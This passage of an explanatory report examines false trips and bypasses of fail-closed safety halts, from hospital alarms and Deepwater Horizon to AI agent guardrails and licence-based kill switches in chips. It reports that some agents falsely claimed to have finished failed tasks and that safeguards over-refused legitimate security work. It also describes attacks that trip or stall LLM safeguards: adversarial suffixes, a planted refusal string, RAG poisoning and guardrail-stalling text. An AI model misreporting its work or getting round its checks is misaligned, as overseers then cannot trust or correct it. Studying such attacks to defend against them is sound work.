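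A graduated response can remain fail-closed if the full stop is the default. A timer starts when the first stage begins, and the system stops when the timer runs out unless someone has cleared the alarm. OpenAI's 30-minute rule gives staff a similar deadline, but relies on them to pause the activity. A hardware timer would stop it even if nobody answered the page, but every false alarm that staff failed to clear in time would become a false trip. The timer has to be separate from the software it limits, or a fault in that software could leave the system in the slow first stage indefinitely.

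## What do people do when alarms and stops are often false?

When false alarms are frequent, people pay less attention to each alarm, which hospital staff call alarm fatigue, or they disable the mechanism that produces it. An automatic halt fires whether or not anyone is paying attention, so fatigue can't delay the stop. But people still choose the trip point, control the bypass switch and reset the system after a trip.

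Disabling a halt usually does more damage than ignoring an alarm, because a disabled halt misses every danger until someone turns it back on, while a nurse who ignores one alarm can still respond to the next. The three-sensor halt in the industrial example misses about one danger in 1,400. If operators bypassed it for one day a year, and dangers came at random times, it would miss about one in 290.

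### A thousand testers and one dangerous command

In 2026 Anthropic compared people with auto mode, the classifier that checks Claude Code's commands. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

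The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early in a session, but about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's rate didn't change with the length of the session.

Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and people blocked six that auto mode allowed. Both allowed another 110. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the detection rate only from auto mode's 89.0% to 89.6%.

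Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results when it announced that auto mode would become the default. The testers weren't risking their own projects, so they may have been less careful than people are with their own files. The experiment also didn't measure mistaken blocks, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The 89% probably depends on how obvious the danger was, since auto mode missed 81% of unsafe actions when Ji and colleagues tested it on vaguer requests. The artificial setting is less likely to explain the fall from 17% to 5%, because it was the same throughout, although some testers may have hurried towards the end.

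People did better in two smaller experiments where unsafe requests were common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, and participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of these. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), half of all requests were unsafe, and people given an ordinary prompt blocked 45% of the unsafe ones. The tasks were too different for a direct comparison, but the results suggest that people check more carefully when they expect to find something unsafe. Real dangers are rare, so Anthropic's set-up was closer to ordinary work in that respect.

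Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show carelessness, because if one command in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they read some requests closely.

Some users admit to paying less attention over time. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 115 software practitioners about permission requests from AI agents. About 48% said they read the requests carefully, 21% said they approved by default, and 34% said they had become less careful over time. But 77% said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely than other requests.

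*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined records of 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate for this code rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second. Comments per review fell by 22% between their earliest tenth of reviews and their latest. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. However, the agents' code may have improved, and the study had no direct measure of its quality.

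The same inattention could lead staff to restart tasks that an automatic halt had rightly stopped. If staff in the million-task example reviewed every trip before restarting the task, but recognised a real danger only 13.6% of the time, they would restart about eight of the nine dangerous tasks that the halt had stopped. The halt's net gain would fall from $80 million to about $2 million. Staff would probably examine a stopped system more carefully than a routine prompt, though perhaps not after a hundred false trips in a row.

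### How false alarms affect nurses

In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, a study of alarm fatigue, researchers filmed 36 nurses and 40 patients at a children's hospital for 210 hours. Only 12.9% of alarms about a patient's condition in intensive care, and 1.0% on the general ward, required action. The rest were false readings or correct readings that needed no response.

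The researchers then measured how long nurses took to reach a patient after a potentially critical alarm, when no staff were in the room. Nurses took longer when the same patient's monitor had recently produced many alarms that needed no action.

| Alarms needing no action in the previous two hours | Response time, intensive care | Response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
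| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

These are estimates from a statistical model, and the differences between the last two rows could be due to chance. The study was also too small to account for workload, and a nurse whose patient sets off 80 alarms may simply be busier.

Responding more slowly may also be sensible. A later study by the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia used 551 hours of video of 38 nurses and 100 patients. Only about 0.5% of more than 11,000 alarms needed action, and delayed responses endangered no patients, HealthDay reported. Christopher Bonafide, who led the study, said the nurses were good at predicting which alarms would matter. But with so few important alarms, the study could easily have missed a rare disaster.

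Staff may also keep responding quickly to the most serious alarms when alarms become more frequent. In *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) analysed 396,011 alarms recorded over two months in three Swedish emergency departments. Staff typically confirmed the most severe kind within 11 seconds and a less severe kind within 132 seconds. An extra 128 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of one second for the severe alarms and about 27 seconds for the less severe ones. The researchers couldn't tell which alarms were false.

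### Switching the protection off

Besides responding slowly to alarms, many nurses disable or silence them. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, a review of the research, reports that more than half do.

Factory workers also bypass machine guards. In 2006 the HVBG, then the federation of Germany's industrial accident insurers, reported on a survey of workplace safety specialists. The specialists estimated that workers in metalworking bypassed about 37% of protective devices, permanently or temporarily, and that bypassing played a part in about a quarter of machine accidents. These figures were informed estimates, not inspection results. Workers bypassed guards partly because of false trips, but also because the guards slowed them down or blocked their view while they set up a machine or cleared a fault. People might therefore still be tempted to disable a halt that never tripped falsely.

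False alarms were more directly involved on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico where an explosion killed eleven people on 20 April 2010. Mike Williams, the rig's chief electronics technician, testified to the official investigation that the general alarm had been set to "inhibited" for about a year. Sensors still reported gas and fire to a panel on the bridge, but the alarm sounded across the rig only if someone on the bridge set it off by hand. Williams said the rig's leaders didn't want false alarms to wake people at three in the morning. Transocean, which owned the rig, defended the setting as accepted practice at sea, meant to keep minor local problems from waking everyone.

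With this setting, a person had to decide to sound the alarm, which would otherwise have been automatic. According to crew testimony, the bridge panel showed several gas alarms that night, but nobody sounded the general alarm until after the first explosion. It is uncertain whether an automatic alarm would have saved anyone, because the gas ignited within minutes and most of those who died were working near the well.

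Williams also testified that an automatic shutdown system was in bypass. It was meant to cut power to the drilling cabin if gas got in, so that a spark couldn't ignite the gas. When he tried to restore it, he said, a supervisor objected that it had been that way for five years.

Users of AI agents can disable protection much more easily. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start with permission checks off, and 48% of active command-line users have created rules that let the agent run practically any code without asking. A check that would catch 89% of dangerous commands when on would catch only about 67% if users switched it off in a quarter of sessions and dangerous commands were spread evenly across sessions.

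*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files (2026)* examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files. In 80 of them (28%), the user had turned on automatic approval. To tell how much automatic approval adds to the risk, we would also need to know how many users without damage had turned it on. If a quarter of all users had, matching the share of Claude Code sessions that use it, 28% would be close to what we'd expect if automatic approval added no risk.

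People who turn off approval prompts may still watch the agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* cites Anthropic measurements suggesting that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt the agent more often. Users can interrupt only what they notice in time, so watching is a poor substitute for an automatic halt meant to stop fast or hidden dangers.

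### Are fewer alarms always safer?

Air traffic controllers seem to cope well with false alarms. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar records to study 497 warnings that two aircraft might come too close. About 47% were false, but controllers at centres with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

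The likely reason is that controllers can see the same aircraft on their screens and quickly check an alert. A false alert also usually concerns two aircraft that really are fairly close together. This may not hold when nearly every alert is false. Experts classified 313 of 315 such alerts in one West African airspace as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness (2024)*. Someone who resets a halt on an AI agent may have neither advantage, because it can be unclear why the detector tripped and the agent's record may run to thousands of steps.

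In laboratory experiments, researchers distinguish two kinds of trust in an alarm. Compliance means acting when the alarm sounds, and reliance means carrying on with other work while it is silent. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006), students kept a moving target centred on a screen while an imperfect alarm helped them monitor a separate system. An alarm that often missed problems reduced only reliance, since students began checking the system themselves. An alarm that often sounded falsely reduced both, and harmed overall performance more.

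In an experiment with student pilots, reported in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, more false alerts made the pilots less likely to comply, but they performed better on the task they were doing at the same time. A sensitive alarm gives more false alerts but seldom misses a real problem, so people can attend to other tasks while it is silent.

Raising the trip point interrupts people less often, but an automatic halt then misses every danger below the new level. If a halt relies on people to investigate, they may make up for some of those misses by looking at each remaining case more carefully.

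*Oversight Has a Capacity (2026)* makes this argument with a model of a reviewer who gets tired. Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of dangerous actions in the first 50 requests of a session and 5% after that, roughly as Anthropic's testers did. If an agent asks about all 200 of its actions, and each is equally likely to be dangerous, the reviewer will catch 8% of the dangerous ones. If software sends only the 40 most suspicious actions, and these include 90% of the dangerous ones, the reviewer will catch about 15%. Asking less often is safer here, but only because the software rarely leaves out a dangerous action.

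Yan's experiment shows that fewer prompts don't help by themselves. One group first set standing rules that allowed, forbade or required the agent to ask about each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. This group received 10.9 prompts on average, compared with 18 for participants who reviewed every action. But it blocked only 40% of the agent's unrequested actions, while those who reviewed every action blocked 59.6%.

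The group chose "ask" for 114 of its 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. When the agent asked about an unrequested action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who were asked about every action. Setting the rules may have made them feel they had already dealt with the risk, but the experiment didn't test why. Yan added participants to this group after the initial random assignment, which makes the comparison slightly less reliable.

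### What the remedies have achieved

Some intensive care units have tried to reduce false alarms, with mixed results. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies from intensive care. In one, adjusting the limits for heart and breathing rates by about 15% cut unneeded alarms by up to 43%. In another, tailoring the limits to each patient increased the total number of alarms. The review also cites a broader analysis that found only a small average effect on alarm frequency. Few of the studies measured whether patients came to less harm.

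Training has had modest results. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, the share of alarms that nurses handled effectively rose from 38.9% to 46.9% after they received a manual on managing alarms. Sowan, Gomez and colleagues (2016) found in *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* that new default limits and a standard training session didn't do enough to reduce alarm fatigue.

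A short delay before an alarm sounds can prevent many alarms without changing the thresholds that trigger them. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* recorded 565,413 alarms in a Kenyan newborn unit, of which 87% lasted 30 seconds or less. A 30-second delay would leave about 73,500 alarms. That delay may be acceptable when a nurse takes minutes to arrive anyway, but not when an AI agent can do harm within seconds.

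Better explanations help people make better decisions, though somewhat more slowly. Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, using one of four kinds of prompt, in a test simpler than a real workday.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Typical decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
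| The user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the combined consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that the further gain from spelling out the consequence could be due to chance. Someone who answers 100 prompts a day would spend about 55 minutes on the most informative kind, compared with 27 minutes on the shortest. Twelve requests are also too few to show whether people would still read the explanations after a month. The equivalent for a halt is to show the person resetting it which reading caused the trip and what the system was about to do.

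Investigating every trip can prevent later ones by removing their causes. The nuclear industry says its work on single-point vulnerabilities did this. But all US reactors together trip only a few dozen times a year. The halt in the million-task example trips about 1,009 times, and reviewing each trip for half an hour would take one person about 12 weeks. A company with that many trips would have to group similar ones or review a sample, which might miss a rare real danger.

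Operators sometimes need a bypass, for example to test a sensor without stopping the plant. Plants commonly require someone to authorise each bypass, log it and set an end time. Engineering judgment supports this practice more than measured reductions in accidents do. A bypass that ends automatically after an eight-hour shift can't stay on for five years unless people keep renewing it. The log can also reveal a halt with too many false trips, because operators will bypass it more often.

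Developers of AI agents have begun to limit bypasses too. When a user turns on auto mode, Claude Code suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, and restores it when the user leaves the mode. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 58% of practitioners wanted lasting records or audit logs of what agents do. But 42% said they sometimes skimmed or skipped an agent's written reasoning because they were short of time, tired or had too much information, so someone may need to be assigned to read the logs.

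Designers can set a limit on false trips before people lose patience with them. IEC 61511 already requires such a limit for each safety function in a process plant, and *CURA (2026)* applies one to agents that operate a computer. Its monitor tracks an agent's behaviour and raises an alarm when the evidence of failure is strong enough, while keeping false alarms within a chosen limit. It typically gave 31 steps of warning. The agent's own reports were a poor guide to failure, since 64 of its 71 failed runs ended with a claim that it had finished the task. The study didn't test whether people respond better to alarms when false ones are limited.

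A company can base the budget on how many trips its staff have time to investigate. If a team can properly examine 20 trips a week and its agents carry out a million tasks a week, the false positive rate has to stay below about 0.002%, a fiftieth of the rate in the example. If the detector can't do that without missing too many dangers, the company will need more reviewers or a milder first response that doesn't require a person to reset it.

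## Can someone set off the halt on purpose?

Anyone who can imitate the danger or cut off the permission to run can stop a fail-closed system, often without breaking into it. Security engineers call this a denial of service. A limit on false trips is reliable only if nobody is trying to exceed it. If a team can investigate 20 trips a week, someone who knows how to trigger the halt might do so 20 times in an afternoon.

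Published error rates are a poor guide to this risk because they are averages over ordinary work, while an attacker looks for a harmless input that trips the halt every time. Voting among three sensors doesn't help if all three pick up the same fake signal.

An attacker can trigger a halt by feeding the sensor false input, causing the detector to misinterpret the sensor's readings, delaying the permission the system is waiting for, or abusing the authority to order a stop.

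### Traffic cones and robotaxis

In the summer of 2023, an anonymous group called Safe Street Rebel began putting traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars in San Francisco to protest companies testing them there. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* describes dozens of incidents over a few months. According to Mission Local, the cars stopped because they treated the cones as signs of an emergency.

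KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* reports that robotaxis stopped by a cone stayed put until a technician came to reset them. A human driver would have got out and moved the cone. With the robotaxis, a protester could block a lane for much longer than the few seconds it took to place one.

Waymo said it would call the police on anyone who interfered with its cars, according to TechSpot. The threat may not deter people much. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports about 30 incidents since Waymo started its Denver service in September 2026, in which a man stops his car in front of a robotaxi, traps it with cones and throws eggs at it. Waymo put the total cost at roughly $2,000, and the district attorney's office said that without damage it didn't believe there had been a crime, according to Tangermann (2026), in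 *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones*. The man's motive is unknown, but his car is registered to a company that supplies cars to drivers for Lyft, a competitor of Waymo. If anyone can trip a halt, people who would profit from the stop can do so as well as protesters.

### Making a safeguard refuse

Words alone can trip a language model's safeguards, even when nobody intends it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from an authorised competition in defending computer networks. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of requests that contained terms associated with attacks, compared with 11.2% of equivalent requests without such terms.

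In *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024) tested how often an attacker could cause such refusals deliberately. They added short pieces of text to safe requests and counted how many the safeguard then blocked. Their main target was Llama Guard 3, a classifier that Meta publishes for download.

| What the attacker had | Safeguard | Safe requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
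| Full access to the classifier | Llama Guard 3 | 82–99% |
| Only its answers | Llama Guard 3 | 51–87% |
| Only its answers | GPT-4o | 12–16% |
| Text developed against Llama Guard 3 | GPT-4o | 0.7% |

The attack was much weaker against a model whose internals were secret. It also requires a way to insert text into the victim's requests, such as tampering with a configuration file, and someone with that access could often do worse than cause refusals. The models date from 2024, so the rates for current ones may be quite different. Zhang and colleagues tried two defences, which reduced the attack's success but left the classifier catching fewer than 30% of unsafe requests and flagging more than 10% of safe ones.

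An attacker can also choose which questions go unanswered. In *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), researchers planted documents in a collection that an AI system searched before answering. The system retrieved them for more than 97% of the targeted questions and never for unrelated ones, so other users would not have noticed the attack.

Some attackers have used a trigger that the developer built. Anthropic published a piece of test text that made its Claude models refuse, so that programmers could check how their software handled a refusal. Anyone could plant this text where a model would read it. clawtom (2026) recounts in *The Refusal String Attack* that someone put it on a Wikipedia talk page, which ended every scheduled agent run that fetched the page. If an application kept the text in its conversation history, each later request failed until someone cleared the history. Anthropic had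 disabled the trigger by May 2026, according to Frichette, in *[Deprecated] Claude Magic String Denial of Service*. Industrial safety systems also need test functions, and a test function that stops the system needs as much protection as the real trip.

An attacker may be able to get something dangerous past a detector by making it stop. *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (Schneier, 2026) describes spyware that carried text apparently meant to make AI scanners refuse to examine it. Conventional scanning methods still worked. The trick succeeds only if the surrounding software treats a refusal as a clean result. A fail-closed scanner would instead quarantine any file it couldn't finish reading.

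### Holding up permission

Some AI agents must wait for a guardrail, such as the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode, to approve their actions. An attacker who can't change the verdict may still be able to delay it. In *From Shield to Target*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted text in web pages and files that made guardrails reason at great length. On a mock shopping site, the average check time rose from 1.3 to 35 seconds.

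The designer then has to decide whether to block or allow an action when its safety check takes too long. Zhou and colleagues tried both settings on ten shopping tasks, with a 30-second limit. When a timeout blocked the action, the guardrail stopped 34 of the agent's 55 actions, and the agent finished three tasks instead of its usual five. When a timeout allowed the action, the agent finished six, but on one of them it filled in payment details and submitted the order without a completed safety check. Ten tasks are too few to measure the lost work precisely, but they show that one attack can cause either a false trip or a missed demand, depending on the setting.

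The delay can spread to agents that never read the planted text. In a test where four agents shared one guardrail, a single check lasted more than 12 minutes, and the system's throughput fell by 23.3%. A more capable guardrail didn't solve the problem, because stronger models followed the planted text more closely and reasoned for longer.

If chips run on licences that expire, an attacker could force a halt by blocking renewals or destroying the keys that sign them. Nvidia has objected that any kill switch in a chip would be a gift to hackers.

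### Stop orders that anyone can send

Polish trains have an emergency radio signal, called radio-stop, that makes every train in range brake. The older analogue version can't distinguish a railway worker's signal from anyone else's. Over one weekend in August 2023, false signals stopped or delayed nearly 100 trains, according to Radio Poland's *False emergency signals stop trains across Poland* (2023). TVN24's *Another series of train stoppages due to false alarms* reports that false signals stopped another 25 trains the following Tuesday, with an average delay of seven minutes. Those delays total about three hours. Prosecutors charged two men, one of them a police officer.

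In a statement carried by Radio Kraków, the head of the company that runs the tracks said the system had prevented many dangerous events, and that false signals were fairly common but never affected safety. Poland's internal security agency, ABW, said a later case had risked a major disaster. Its *Mężczyzna, który zatrzymywał pociągi systemem radio-stop, ujęty na gorącym uczynku* describes the arrest of a 57-year-old man who had been stopping trains on bridges in Wrocław for more than a year. Neither statement gives evidence on how often a false stop leads to an accident.

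A channel without proper authentication may let an attacker disable the brakes as well as apply them. In July 2025 the US cybersecurity agency, CISA, warned about the radio link between the front and rear of some trains. According to the agency's notice, quoted in Luczak's *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory*, an attacker could use the link to cause a sudden stop or make the brakes fail. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, said no software fix was planned because the weakness lies in the shared protocol.

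### Triton: intruders who didn't want a stop

In 2017, hackers broke into the safety system of a refinery, reportedly in Saudi Arabia, and installed malware known as Triton. According to an indictment described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Four Russian Government Employees Charged in Two Historical Hacking Campaigns*, they meant to stop the safety system from working while it appeared normal, so they could later damage the plant. Instead, the malware caused a fault, and the safety controllers shut the refinery down twice. No court has tested these allegations.

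Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* explains that some of the controllers went into a failed-safe state, which automatically stopped the process. These were false trips by the usual definition, since the refinery was running normally, but they exposed the intruders. A fail-open system with the same fault would have kept the refinery running without protection, as the hackers wanted.

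The first shutdown didn't expose them, though. Purdue cyberTAP, a university cybersecurity programme, notes that the plant called in investigators only after the second shutdown, a couple of months later. Staff who are used to false trips may blame a trip on faulty equipment and restart. An unexplained safety-system trip is a reason to look for an intruder, even if every reading from the plant was normal.

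### Checking who may trip the halt

Verifying a stop order before obeying it can prevent false halts, but any such check can also reject or delay a true order. A train travelling at 120 kilometres per hour covers a kilometre in 30 seconds, so a 30-second check could make a warning about a blocked track useless.

| Safeguard | Effect on deliberate false trips | How it can weaken a true trip |
|---|---|---|
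| Authenticated orders | Blocks people without a valid key | A key is lost, or the receiver can't read it |
| Approval by several people | Blocks one dishonest or deceived person | Too few of them answer in time |
| A limit on what one trigger can stop | Makes each one smaller | A widespread danger needs many triggers |
| Stops that expire | Makes each one shorter | The danger resumes if nobody extends the stop |
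| A protected restart path | Restores service sooner | Staff restart before they find the cause |

Authentication is hard to add to a system already in use. Polish railways can't switch off the old signal until all trains and control posts can use a digital one, because some trains would miss a real warning. The track company estimated that replacing the radios would cost about 200 million zloty. In January 2025, Ministerstwo Infrastruktury (2025), the infrastructure ministry, told parliament that a coded digital signal should end the abuse, but that it couldn't give a completion date. Even then, a valid key shows only where an order came from, not whether the sender is honest. Nor can a key prevent someone from setting off a halt by placing a traffic cone where a sensor will detect it.

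Requiring several people to approve a stop works like voting between sensors. Suppose each of three officials can be reached in time on 90% of occasions and has a 1% chance per year of being bribed or tricked into ordering a false stop.

| Who must agree | True order succeeds | False order in a given year |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 99.9% | 3% |
| Any two of three | 97.2% | 0.03% |
| All three | 72.9% | 0.0001% |

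Two out of three is a good compromise here and more dependable than a single official, who would miss one true order in ten. But these figures assume that the officials fail independently. One convincing fake report could deceive all three, and a failed phone network could make all three unreachable. They also need minutes to confer, which is too slow for a fast danger.

Limiting how many agents one trigger can stop avoids that delay. If each of Zhou and colleagues' four agents had its own guardrail, the planted text would have held up only the agent that read it. But stopping only the ten agents nearest the alarm, for example, may not contain a danger that spreads, such as an agent copying itself across a company's network.

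Even if each halt expires quickly, an attacker can keep the system stopped by tripping the halt again as soon as it ends. If the designer responds by having the halt ignore any source that raises three false alarms in an hour, an attacker could raise three on purpose, then do the real damage while the halt is ignoring that source.

Polish railways rely mostly on a quick restart. Radio Kraków quotes the track company's head as saying that the dispatcher and driver speak immediately after a signal, and that if it was false, the trains are moving again within minutes. Because people check only after the train has stopped, the check can't delay a true stop. This approach works only if the restart doesn't depend on the channel under attack, since an attacker who could send false restart orders would be more dangerous than one who could send false stops.

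Explaining why a system halted speeds up the restart, but it can also help an attacker. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic said it would give software developers a reason when their requests to Fable 5 were flagged. The reason lets a legitimate user correct the request, but it also shows someone trying to cause refusals which attempts worked. A designer could give the detailed reason only to the account's owner.

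These safeguards can also work together. Anyone might be able to stop one agent for ten minutes, but stopping all of them, or extending the stop to a day, would require approval from two of three officials. The initial stop would then be fast, and an impostor could do little with it.

### Does this rule out fail-closed halts?

Critics could argue that a fail-closed halt gives attackers a weapon they wouldn't otherwise have. Whether that outweighs its protection depends on what attackers want. Let N<sub>S</sub> be the number of deliberate false trips a year and C the cost of each. Let N<sub>D</sub> be the number of attacks a year that would do serious harm if the system kept running when its protection failed, and L the loss from each. Fail-closed is the cheaper design when:

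N<sub>S</sub> × C < N<sub>D</sub> × L

Suppose a stopped system loses $10,000 an hour, and pranksters, rivals and extortionists trip it 50 times a year. Suppose also that a fail-open design would allow one attack a year that does $10 million of damage. If each stop lasts an hour, the stops cost $500,000 a year, and fail-closed is far cheaper. But if each stop lasts a day, they cost $12 million, and fail-open is cheaper. A faster restart probably also reduces the number of deliberate trips (N<sub>S</sub>), because a stop that lasts minutes is worth less to a rival or an extortionist.

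The Triton attackers wanted the plant to keep running, which favours fail-closed. The case for fail-closed is weaker when the stop itself puts someone in danger. *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle* (Barmann, 2026) reports a vandalism incident that left a passenger helpless and in grave danger inside a Waymo. If a robotaxi stops for anything in its path, an attacker can halt it by standing in front of it. A large training run is safe to stop but expensive to hold. At the earlier estimate of $1.2 million for a day-long stop, a rival who could trip the halt once a week would cost the developer about $62 million a year and take away a seventh of its computing time.

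A designer can also decide separately for each action whether a failed check should halt it. If the guardrail on the shopping agent times out, the agent could keep browsing but wait for review before paying. The attacker could then delay purchases but couldn't get one through unreviewed.

The comparison should count only the attacks that the halt makes possible or easier. The man in Denver first blocks the robotaxis with his own car, which would stop a human driver too, and then puts out the cones.

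## How would a halt built into AI chips work, and what would trip it by mistake?

The simplest way to stop an AI chip is to cut the power to its building, but only someone who controls the building can do that. This won't work if smugglers have moved the chip abroad or its owner doesn't want to stop. Several researchers have therefore proposed building the halt into the chip, so that it applies wherever the chip goes. Petrie (2025) points out in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* that nobody can reliably send an off signal to a chip in an unknown building with no internet connection. The designs instead work like a deadman's switch, stopping the chip when its permission to run expires.

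A late renewal causes a false trip even if nothing is broken. Any estimate of how often late renewals or other faults would stop a chip has to start from assumed failure rates.

### Licences checked by firmware

The quickest version to build needs no new circuits, only changes to firmware, the low-level code that runs a chip's internal controllers. Many chips load firmware only if it carries the manufacturer's digital signature. In 2024 the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, and the Center for a New American Security both proposed putting offline licensing into firmware. The licence is a small signed file, so someone can carry it to a chip that is offline. Both organisations had export controls in mind, since a smuggled chip would stop when its licence ran out. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, think a firmware update might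 add licence checks to existing chips.

If the licence expires on a set date, the chip needs a trustworthy clock, and a clock that runs fast will end the licence early. If the licence covers a set amount of computing, the chip needs only a counter.

A mistake in the licence check itself could stop every chip at once. A similar failure occurred on 12 August 2008 in VMware's ESX, software that lets one server run many virtual machines. The developers had left an expiry date from a test version in the finished product, so on that day ESX began to treat valid licences as expired. Virtual machines already running were unaffected, but customers couldn't start any others until VMware supplied a fix.

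Intel once sold a milder version of this idea for laptops. Its anti-theft service, which ended in 2015, could lock a laptop that missed a scheduled check-in, and an owner locked out by mistake could type in a recovery password. An export-control licence can't include such a password, because the owner may be the person the licence is meant to stop.

### Ten thousand small locks

Petrie's off-switch would spread thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, through the chip instead of relying on a single firmware check. Each block would check its own licences and control a simple but essential operation, such as passing data from one part of the chip to another.

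When the chip powers on, a block's usage allowance is zero, so the block passes no data. The block then generates a nonce, a random 128-bit number used only once. The owner forwards the nonce to whoever authorises the chip's use, perhaps a regulator. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that nonce with a private key. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its circuit and adds a set amount to its allowance. Each operation then reduces the allowance by one. If the allowance reaches zero before another licence arrives, the block stops passing data.

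Because each licence fits only one nonce, the owner can't use it twice. The public key can check signatures but can't create them, so the chip doesn't have to hold any secret.

A block needs up to 40,000 transistors, most of them for checking signatures. Ten thousand blocks would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. These figures are design estimates, and Petrie warns that the blocks could complicate the chip's layout despite their small size.

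Although the circuits are small, the licensing service would need a lot of capacity. Petrie assumes each block gets two licences a day. For a million chips with 10,000 blocks each, the authoriser would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second.

### One locked block can stop the chip

To use a chip without permission, someone would have to overcome most of its blocks without damaging anything, but a single block that locks by mistake can spoil the whole computation. The blocks therefore behave like sensors in one-out-of-N voting, which is prone to false trips.

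If each of N blocks has a probability q of locking wrongly in a year, and the blocks fail independently, the probability that the chip stops is:

1 − (1 − q)<sup>N</sup>

| Yearly chance that a block locks wrongly | Chips stopped per year, with 10,000 blocks each | Stops in a cluster of 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 9.5% | 26 a day |
| 1 in a million | 1.0% | 2.7 a day |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 2 a week |
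| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 10 a year |

Large training runs would still be possible at a rate of one in a million. Meta's Llama 3 run had unexpected interruptions at a rate of about 17 per 100 GPUs a year, which developers already cope with, and the blocks would add about one more, or 6%. The owner would lose a little time if a new licence clears the lock, but would lose the chip if the block has broken. If every lock were permanent, a cluster of 100,000 chips would lose about 1,000 a year, worth about $30 million at an assumed $30,000 each.

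Locking some blocks might also do more damage than a clean stop. Petrie suggests that certain blocks could handle addition. If one of these locked and the chip kept running but added incorrectly, the errors could spoil a training run for some time before anyone noticed.

A designer could reduce false trips by letting the chip run with one block locked. At a false-trip rate of one in a million per block, the share of chips stopped each year would fall from 1% to about 0.005%. Manufacturers already do something similar when they sell processors with a few faulty cores switched off. However, a chip that can work without some of its locks is less secure.

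Petrie recommends several independently designed kinds of block, so that one flaw can't unlock the whole chip. With one-out-of-N voting, this variety can make false trips more likely, because a flaw in any one design is enough to stop the chip. If each design has a 1% chance of a flaw that eventually locks good chips, using three designs raises the chance that at least one has such a flaw to about 3%. In a chemical plant, by contrast, using different kinds of sensor helps prevent shared false trips.

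Petrie acknowledges that flawed blocks could stop legitimate work, and expects the methods chip makers use for other components to keep this risk low. This expectation is reasonable for broken circuits. A manufacturer could also test it by shipping chips whose blocks record when they would have locked but don't stop anything. If 30,000 such chips ran for a year without one false lock, the manufacturer could be 95% confident that the true rate was below 0.01% per chip per year. But the test wouldn't reveal a fault like VMware's, which has no effect until a certain date.

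### When a licence arrives late

The length of a licence works like a trip point. A shorter licence stops a misused chip sooner, but it also means that a shorter interruption can cause a false trip.

Suppose a data centre occasionally loses contact with the authoriser. The outages last six hours on average and their lengths follow an exponential distribution, so longer outages are rarer. The chips renew their licences when half the licence period is left, and each renewal restores the full period. In the worst case, the data centre loses contact just before a renewal.

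| Licence period | Outage the chips can always survive | Chance that an outage stops them, at worst | Longest a chip can run after approval ends |
|---|---|---|---|
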